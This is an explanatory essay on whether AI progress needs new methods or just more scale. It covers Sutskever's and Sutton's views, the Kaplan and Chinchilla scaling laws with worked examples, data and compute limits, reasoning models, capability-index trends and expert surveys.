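# Whether AI progress needs new methods or more scale, and how research timelines differ from company timelines

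## What the argument says

Since about 2020, AI companies have improved their systems mainly by scaling, which means applying known methods with more computing power, more data and larger models. Many researchers think that scaling today's methods will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and that a scientific discovery is needed first. Others expect continued scaling to be enough. This disagreement matters for forecasts because a company can schedule the construction of a data centre but cannot schedule a discovery in the same way.

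Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argues that the field is going back to research after years of scaling. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tried many ideas and looked for interesting results. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, because the language model GPT-3 and the first scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute) had convinced the field that one recipe would keep improving with larger models, more data and more compute. Now, he said, the computers are so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming everything.

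Sutskever's dates are approximate, as he acknowledged. For example, OpenAI's o1, an early demonstration of what trial-and-reward training can do for step-by-step reasoning, came out in 2024, well within his age of scaling. He also has a stake in the answer. His company has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so its prospects depend on new ideas mattering more than scale.

The classic text on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. His main conclusion from seventy years of AI research is that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a problem. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the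 game. Some twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges. Each time, according to Sutton, the built-in knowledge helped at first and later held progress back.

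The essay makes a narrower claim than that scaling today's models will be enough. Sutton was writing about which kind of method wins in the long run, and he did not claim that the methods of 2019 were sufficient. The winning methods needed abundant computation, but somebody also had to find a way to use it. His own examples include chess and Go, which were two decades apart. Sutton and Sutskever could therefore both be right. The next breakthrough may well be a general learning method that improves with more computation, and it may still arrive at a time nobody can predict.

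### How companies make a language model, and what they scale

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a training program then alters the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Sutskever sees two strengths in this stage. There is an enormous amount of text, and nobody has to think hard about which text to include. More pre-training also made models better at nearly everything at once. The weakness is that the supply of text is finite.

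Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, usually comes afterwards. The model receives a problem, typically one whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise or a piece of code. It may work through thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it offers a solution. The program grades the solution, and that grade is the training signal for every step that led to it. Each attempt therefore uses a lot of computing, and the model learns relatively little from it. Staff also have to decide which tasks to train on, which pre-training didn't require. Sutskever suspects that they often take inspiration, without quite meaning to, from the tests they want a new model to do well on. That could help explain why models score so well on hard tests yet reintroduce a bug they fixed a minute earlier.

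After training, a model still uses computation for every answer it gives, which is called inference compute. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering uses much more of it, but often improves the answers to hard problems.

Companies can scale by increasing training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They can also add data or parameters, or let the finished model reason for longer. A new method changes how people build or train systems and gives results that older methods did not give at the same cost.

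Sutskever's example of a better method is the value function, which estimates, partway through a task, how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. A model with a good value function could likewise detect after a thousand steps that a line of proof was hopeless, and learn from the mistake immediately. Sutskever thinks training without value functions could achieve all the same results, only more slowly. Under the proviso about cost, value functions would still count as a new method, because a large enough saving determines whether a company with a fixed budget gets the result at all.

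The line between scale and method blurs once a new method works, because companies then scale it. For example, researchers first had to find out how to make reinforcement learning work on long chains of reasoning in language models. Companies have since devoted large amounts of computing to it, more than to pre-training according to some social media claims that Sutskever repeated. When Patel asked him what the next recipe for scaling might be, Sutskever said he would hardly call the present activity scaling. He thinks what matters is whether a company is using its computers as productively as it could, though he granted that the distinction becomes ambiguous. Observers can therefore describe the same events as unbroken scaling since 2020, or as a discovery that kept the trend going when pre-training ran short. A workable convention is to call finding out that a method works discovery, and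 doing more of it afterwards scaling.

A new idea may also need large-scale computing before people accept it. Sutskever stressed how little computing some famous ideas took. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped build, ran on two GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI training runs. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, each used at most 64 GPUs. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. He said researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas, but their computers were too small to show convincingly that the ideas worked.

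### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case against near-term forecasts runs as follows.

1. Scaling has limits, and known methods will meet them before they reach human-level ability.
2. What today's systems lack, somebody has to discover.
3. Discoveries of this kind come slowly, and nobody can predict when.
4. Companies plan in short cycles, which follow funding, product launches and the moves of competitors.
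5. Forecasts that expect human-level AI within a few years, on the strength of recent trends or company plans, are therefore too confident.

The opening premise supports the argument only if the limit it describes falls below the level of ability in question. The finite supply of text is a real limit, but a limit above human performance would not refute the forecasts.

Sutskever supports the second premise by comparing models with people. He regards it as fundamental that models generalize far worse than people do, meaning that they apply less of what they have learned to new situations. Evolution might explain why people see and walk so well, since their ancestors needed both for many millions of years, but it can hardly explain why people learn mathematics and programming so reliably, because those fields are too new. He infers that human learning relies on some principle that machine learning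 has yet to capture, and he takes the human example as proof that a solution exists. As a possible complication, he notes that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume. If so, a difference in scale might explain part of the gap.

The third premise combines the claims that discoveries are slow and that they are unpredictable. Slowness moves the expected date of AGI later, while unpredictability only widens the range of possible dates in both directions, since a discovery nobody can foresee might also come next month. Unpredictability alone therefore makes a confident forecast of AGI by a given year unjustified, but also a confident denial.

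Sutskever, who has worked inside the industry, said companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. More data and more computing will certainly yield something, while telling researchers to come up with an idea offers no such assurance. He thinks this has led everyone to do the same thing and left the industry with more companies than ideas. This helps explain why a company's published dates may reflect what it can buy more than what it can discover. It does not follow that companies fail to make discoveries, since the reasoning models of 2024 came out of a company.

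The conclusion is therefore about how confident a forecast should be. A reader could accept all four premises and still give AGI within five years a substantial probability. The argument also gives forecasters little reason to change their estimates if they have already allowed for a missing discovery that could come at an unknown time.

### Plateau, insufficiency and timing

The claim that scaling "is not enough" can mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

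| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | The gains from scaling are ending | More compute or data, with methods unchanged, goes on bringing gains of the usual size |
| Insufficiency | Scaling still brings gains but cannot by itself reach human-level ability | A system reaches human-level ability through more compute and data alone |
| Timing | The missing methods will probably not arrive on the dates companies plan for | The methods arrive on or before those dates |

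The plateau claim could be true alone. Suppose another thousandfold increase in training would have produced human-level AI, but the text and the money run out first, and a laboratory then finds a cheaper method on schedule. Gains from scaling would have ended, although scaling could in principle have sufficed and nothing arrived late. For the insufficiency claim to be true alone, larger models would have to keep improving at the usual rate without ever acquiring some necessary ability, and a research team would have to supply that ability in the year its company had planned.

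The timing claim does not strictly depend on the insufficiency claim, even though it concerns missing methods. A company might plan its next products around a method that lets models learn on the job. If that method comes years late, while scaling alone slowly reaches the same ability, the company's dates will have been wrong even though scaling was enough.

Sutskever thinks that scale alone is not enough and that AI progress also needs new methods. He expects gains from scaling to plateau only for pre-training, which he expects to run out of data. He estimates that it will take 5 to 20 years to build a system that can learn as well as a person.

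Test results bear mainly on the plateau claim, though less directly than they seem to. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, describes AI capability as accelerating rather than plateauing, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Leading models now outperform human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. Yet one of these models reads an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. These results make it hard to maintain that AI as a whole has stalled. However, they do not isolate what scaling contributed, because the companies changed their methods over the same period, and they do not show whether continuing the current approach will close the remaining gaps.

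### How opinion divides

The best-known survey figure comes from a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% said that "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI (Landymore, *Tip the Scales*). AAAI polled its wider community alongside asking 24 experienced researchers to report on the future of the field. Of the poll's 475 respondents, two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America.

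A clear majority supported the insufficiency claim, a result Landymore called a resounding rebuff to the technology industry. The question did not cover whether scaling still brings gains or when a missing method might turn up, so a respondent could tick "very unlikely" and still expect AGI from some new approach within a few years. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also open to interpretation. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as companies were beginning to scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and respondents may have differed over whether that was a current approach.

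It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. Press accounts, including TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, present it as a share of all 475 respondents, but it may cover only those who chose to answer the AGI questions. Respondents chose their topics, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, while 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on physically embodied AI, warned readers to keep this self-selection in mind.

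Some of the doubt may come from researchers who see a large role for symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic, the older tradition in AI). In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered a question about these techniques put the minimum share needed for human-level reasoning at half or more. Their training gives them reasons to expect that neural networks alone will fall short, but it may also give them the attachment to the alternatives that Sutton warned about. The panel was more guarded. Its chapter on reasoning lists the need for further breakthroughs as an open question, though its members did point to weaknesses in present systems, including long-term planning and continual learning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

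Expert opinion on AGI is weak evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that answers change substantially with the framing of the question, and that no expert has a track record of forecasting this event. Between two similar surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median predicted date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. The heads of the leading laboratories have no track record on AGI either, and they have more to gain from one of the answers. Brodsky's IBM article *Beyond big models* contrasts the AAAI result with suggestions by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that AGI could be within reach.

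A more recent judgement comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, organizes the study, in which a panel answers the same standing questions every five years. The third report appeared in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired its panel of 12, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). Wooldridge also sat on the AAAI panel, and Norvig contributed to the AAAI report's chapter on AGI, so the two reports are not wholly independent.

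The AI100 panel credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021 but finds that limits on data and compute now constrain it. Constantin reports that new high-quality data is growing scarce and that the computing for frontier models costs too much. Yet few people five years ago predicted where AI would be today, according to the last of the panel's 12 takeaways, which Smith (2026) lists in full in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel adds that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people just as much.

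These two findings are compatible because the supply of data and computing is distinct from overall progress. The panel sees the frontier shifting towards reasoning and inference compute, and it expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models. This involves both scaling a recently found method and research that has yet to succeed. The panel expects further surprises if the pace of progress holds, and that pace will now depend more on how quickly researchers find better methods.

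## What more compute and data buy

Companies can commit large sums to a training run with some confidence because a language model's error, called the loss, falls predictably as its size, data and compute grow. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, because e^2 is about 7.4.

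### Two scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two aren't limiting performance. Each doubling of parameters therefore multiplied the loss by the same factor, 0.95, and each tenfold increase in compute, spent as well as possible, would multiply it by about 0.89. The loss hardly depended on whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. The team saw no sign of the curves flattening at the largest scales they tested, but noted that this must happen eventually.

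The paper also recommended that, with ten times the compute, companies make their models 5.5 times larger but train them on only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fit that advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that existing models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

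They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had shrunk. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship bends slightly at larger sizes.

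To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and the other large models of the day on a wide range of tasks. The improvement came from finding a better way to divide the compute between parameters and data. If such findings are called discoveries, as is the convention, then even the standard recipe for scaling includes a discovery.

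### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because the next word in ordinary text is uncertain. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes about a hundred times the compute.

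Here is the formula applied to Chinchilla and to two successive hundredfold increases in compute:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Error from size | Error from data | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 |

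The first hundredfold increase cuts the error above the floor from about 0.25 to about 0.12, but the total loss falls by only 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. This is equivalent to the model choosing among 6.1 equally likely tokens instead of 6.9, with the floor at 5.4. The next hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.06, about half as much. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the scaling law, and would support the plateau claim only if the gains fell short of the curve.

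The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the original fitting procedure had stopped too early because Hoffmann's team averaged the errors it was minimizing instead of summing them, as the team later confirmed. The mistake also explained why the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

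The original constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. The corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366) imply about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in the 2022 paper. The correction therefore does not change the paper's central advice. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute now cuts the error above the floor by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069, but there is less of this error to remove than the original constants implied.

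Forecasts extend such formulas well beyond the models used to fit them, where the formulas are less accurate. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes an alternative formula, reports that the Chinchilla formula's errors on one large collection of training runs were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The new formula's advantage over Chinchilla was large near the fitted range but almost disappeared far from it.

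### From lower error to abilities

People buy a model for what it can do rather than for its loss. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that error falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly appear as error falls. They argue that the weak version is testable but the strong version is not, because it makes no exact prediction about which abilities will appear or when.

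A model's loss and its abilities don't always improve together. The loss is an average over all tokens, and predicting most tokens requires knowing grammar, common phrases and familiar facts. The few tokens on which a proof or a diagnosis depends contribute almost nothing to that average. A model could therefore improve a great deal at mathematics while its loss barely changed, or lower its loss by memorizing more names without becoming more capable.

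When a task has many steps, smooth improvement at each step also produces sudden jumps in how often a model completes the whole task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60%. An observer who saw only the finished tasks would report a new ability, though reliability per step had risen by only four percentage points.

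Chinchilla shows how loosely a model's loss is related to its performance on tasks. By the 2022 formula, its loss should have been about 3% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. No formula for loss would have predicted that score. Still, there is some reason to expect a lower loss to be useful in general. Kaplan and colleagues found that as models got better at predicting the kind of text they were trained on, they also improved on other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia, at roughly the same rate.

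A smooth loss curve doesn't settle whether discoveries are missing. A company cannot infer from it that the next model will have the ability it needs, and the curve doesn't support the claim that scale will never produce that ability either.

### Text, money and electricity

Scaling model size and training data in equal proportion requires a great deal of text. According to one of the methods in the 2022 paper, a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on 292 trillion tokens, using about 30,000 times Chinchilla's compute. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, so such a model would need nearly all of it. They expected companies to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032.

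This limit is somewhat flexible. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same text help almost as much as fresh text. DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla on some sources more than once, including 3.4 passes over its copy of Wikipedia. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work showing that a model of a given size needs fewer tokens when the data is better. But repetition stops helping after a few passes, so a company that has reached that point needs another source of training signal.

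Money may run short sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. At unchanged prices, a hundredfold increase in compute would cost more than $10 billion and, according to the worked example, roughly halve the remaining error. Cheaper computing and more efficient training reduce the cost, but another hundredfold increase would multiply it again.

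Electricity limits how quickly companies can grow their data centres. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated that companies could probably do training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, about ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. It expected power to be the tightest constraint. The estimate was of what was physically feasible, not of whether anyone would pay for it.

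### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then and the best-known test of a much larger pre-trained model. Altman warned that day that it was giant and expensive and would not crush benchmarks. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for its predecessor, GPT-4o. Some users praised its writing and general knowledge, while others saw little return for the price. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service that July.

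GPT-4.5 scored slightly above trend on tests, although many observers took it as a sign that pre-training had hit a wall. It scores 137.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. That is nearly nine points above GPT-4o at its release and about two points above the trend line for models without special training in reasoning. GPT-4.5 looked poor because reasoning models had already overtaken it. OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8.

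GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index. That September, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. Epoch argued that OpenAI could gain more at the time from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another enormous pre-training run. OpenAI has not published the figures. If the estimate is right, a gain of 12 points came without any increase in total training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute alone drives progress. Epoch still expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, so it interpreted the episode as a change in where additional compute was best spent.

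### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues more broadly against relying on scale. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, because regulators were starting to use training compute as a measure of risk. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly.

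Hooker's main evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and found the same trend.

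Parameter count, however, is a poor measure of scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing the loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users has reason to train a small model on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. Falcon therefore had 22 times the parameters of Llama-3 8B but used only about five times the training compute.

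Even so, the comparison supports Hooker. By the 2022 formula, Falcon should have the lower error, about 0.19 above the floor compared with 0.26 for the smaller model. The amount of data cannot explain why the smaller model did better, so better data or better training methods must have made up the difference. The BLOOM comparison is weaker evidence, because BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, far too few by the Chinchilla rule, and because Aya 23 came from the lab Hooker ran at the time.

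In each of these pairs the smaller model is also the newer one, so the comparisons cannot show that size has stopped helping. Meta's Llama 3.1 models are a fairer test because they share a generation and much of their training data. On Epoch's index, the model with 8 billion parameters scores 115, the one with 70 billion scores 125 and the one with 405 billion scores 129. The larger models still scored higher, though the last increase in size added much less than the one before. Hooker's evidence is therefore more relevant to how companies should spend their money than to whether scaling still works.

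### Reinforcement learning and inference

By late 2024, many people in the industry were saying that model scaling was over and that companies should scale inference compute instead. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* called the conclusion about model scaling premature and argued that industry leaders' sudden reversal was a reason to distrust their forecasts.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it supported the new direction with two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for answering. In both, accuracy rose in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, so each equal gain required multiplying the compute by the same factor. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%.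 Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and selecting from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring program raised it to 93%.

Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that multiplying it many times over was cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on chip time to turn its base model V3 into the reasoning model R1, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. Neither figure includes staff or earlier experiments. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch's index and V3 scores 133.1, so DeepSeek gained 6.6 points for about a twentieth of V3's reported cost.

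Reinforcement learning cannot keep growing this easily, because once it takes as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies total training compute several times. It also improves performance more slowly than inference does as compute grows. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared published curves and estimated that it takes about a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

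Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to look for a predictable relationship between compute and performance. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off at a ceiling. Some ceiling is inevitable, since no model can solve more than 100% of its problems, but its height differed between training recipes. Many other design choices affected only how fast a model approached its ceiling. If the pattern holds at the largest scales, a company near a ceiling will gain little from more compute unless it finds a better recipe or new tasks.

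A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer reasoning during inference every time someone asks a question. OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends more compute on each answer, cost ten times as much per token as o3 but scored only half a point higher on Epoch's index, well within the margin of error. The extra expense may still be worthwhile for difficult problems with valuable answers.

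Recent releases differ in whether better performance costs more. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much for 5.7% more performance. Its successor, Fable 5.1, gained four points on another combined index and cost 20% more per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs that index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work and cost less than a third as much to run. These are OpenAI's own figures, but if they are right, higher spending on inference cannot explain the improvement.

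### What the capabilities index shows

Epoch AI's index is the broadest available check on the claim that AI progress has plateaued. Epoch found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Data from the organization METR on how long a task AI systems can complete show a similar acceleration of 40% from October 2024.

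In a later analysis, with data as of 1 September 2026, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The record on that date was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, and no model released over the next two months had beaten it. Epoch then scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. The trend line fitted to the earlier models gives 165.3 for the week of Astra's release, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171, and 168 for mid-November. Progress as measured by this index has not plateaued.

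The line is steady partly because of how the index is scaled. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and works out the other scores from how models compare across tests. A point has no fixed meaning outside the index, so we can't tell whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large in practice as the step from 130 to 140. The tests also favour questions with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best.

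As with the test results in Stanford's AI Index, a steady line does not show which input caused the rise, because companies changed several at once. Pairs of models that differ mainly in one respect give some idea of the separate contributions:

| Models compared | Main difference | Index scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | Size, and with it training compute | 115.4, 125.5, 129.0 |
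| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 133.1, 139.7 |
| o3 and o3-pro | Compute spent on each answer | 147.1, 147.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | Probably less training compute, but more reinforcement learning and newer methods | 137.6, 150.0 |

Most of these scores have margins of error of several points, and none of the pairs is a controlled experiment. R1, for example, also uses more compute per answer than V3. Still, the table shows that a 10-point rise can come from quite different sources.

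Some of the recent rise comes from using more compute at inference. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the index were OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use extra compute on every answer. The effect seems modest, since the standard versions alone gained 8.7 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under nine months, or about 12 points a year.

Epoch AI combines the index with estimates of how much compute each model used to try to separate the effect of training compute from that of better software. Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the index has no data since February 2025 on what a larger model would achieve through pre-training alone.

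## Which abilities are said to need a new method

Researchers who expect scaling to fall short usually accept that scores on tests such as those in Epoch AI's index are rising. They argue that human-level intelligence also requires abilities that current training doesn't produce, and that more of it won't help. They repeatedly cite five such abilities.

| Ability | What today's language models do | Proposed alternative |
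|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples and applying the lesson elsewhere | Need far more text and practice than a person | A more efficient principle of learning, which nobody has published |
| Learning after deployment | Keep fixed parameters and rely on notes or long contexts | Models that change as they work |
| Predicting the physical world | Predict text, or images in full detail | World models that predict in an abstract representation |
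| Learning from experience | Learn from human text, then from tasks that staff prepare | Trial and error in open-ended surroundings |
| Symbolic reasoning | Pick up patterns from examples | Neural networks combined with explicit rules or search |

These abilities overlap, so one discovery might provide several of them. A model that could learn from a few examples could also learn a job while doing it, and a model that could predict the results of its actions would need less trial and error.

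### Learning from few examples

Sutskever illustrated the problem to Patel with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student, only more so, because companies collect every competition problem ever set and generate variations on them. A model trained this way can win competitions without acquiring the judgement that programmers need in other work.

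Someone who heard or read 30,000 words every day would have taken in about 160 million by the age of 15. Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. Sutskever grants that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but he thinks the teenager knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the same mistakes. Patel pointed out that a senior researcher can train a junior one by talking through problems and sharing code, whereas a company has to build a series of tasks with gradable results before a model can learn the same things.

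Driving is a common example. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's driving system has covered. At 30 miles an hour, those miles would take over six million hours. But the comparison exaggerates the human advantage, because a learner driver already has excellent eyesight and years of experience moving about in the world. Sutskever recalled that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive. He therefore puts more weight on skills that humans developed recently, such as mathematics and programming.

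Even for recent skills, though, evolution may matter more than Sutskever allows. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into people's value function, their running sense of how well things are going, and that emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. If so, emotions could also help someone learn algebra, and evolution may have supplied much of the ability to learn it without supplying any knowledge of algebra itself. Researchers would still have to reproduce that ability, though it might depend on a collection of parts rather than the single principle he infers.

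Sutskever said he has opinions about what the principle is, but that circumstances prevent him from discussing them. Outsiders therefore have no proposal to test and must rely on the human example.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that there is a puzzle here but guesses that it doesn't matter. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, he pointed out that a model starts from random parameters, while a human brain starts with a structure that evolution built. He therefore places pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, with some of those trillions of tokens making up for the evolutionary history that the model lacks. He sees the way a finished model handles new material in its context (the text it can take into account at one time) as closer to how a person learns, and he finds models very good at it.

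A company also pays for inefficient training only once, because every copy of the model starts with what was learned. The inefficiency matters most where there is little to learn from, as with a firm's unwritten procedures or a research question that nobody has studied.

### Learning after deployment

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while people use it. Today's language models don't, because their parameters stay fixed once training ends. After a firm has used a model for a year, the model contains no more information about the firm than it did on the first day, so people have to supply that information again whenever a task requires it. Developers cannot simply leave the training running, because training on new material tends to damage what the model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

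Sutskever thinks the term AGI has led people to overlook this ability. The term suggests a finished mind that can already do every job, but people aren't general by that standard either, since each person lacks most knowledge and learns on the job. He would rather build something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old that could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a model could do different jobs and pool what they learned, which people cannot do. The combined model might become superintelligent without anyone redesigning it.

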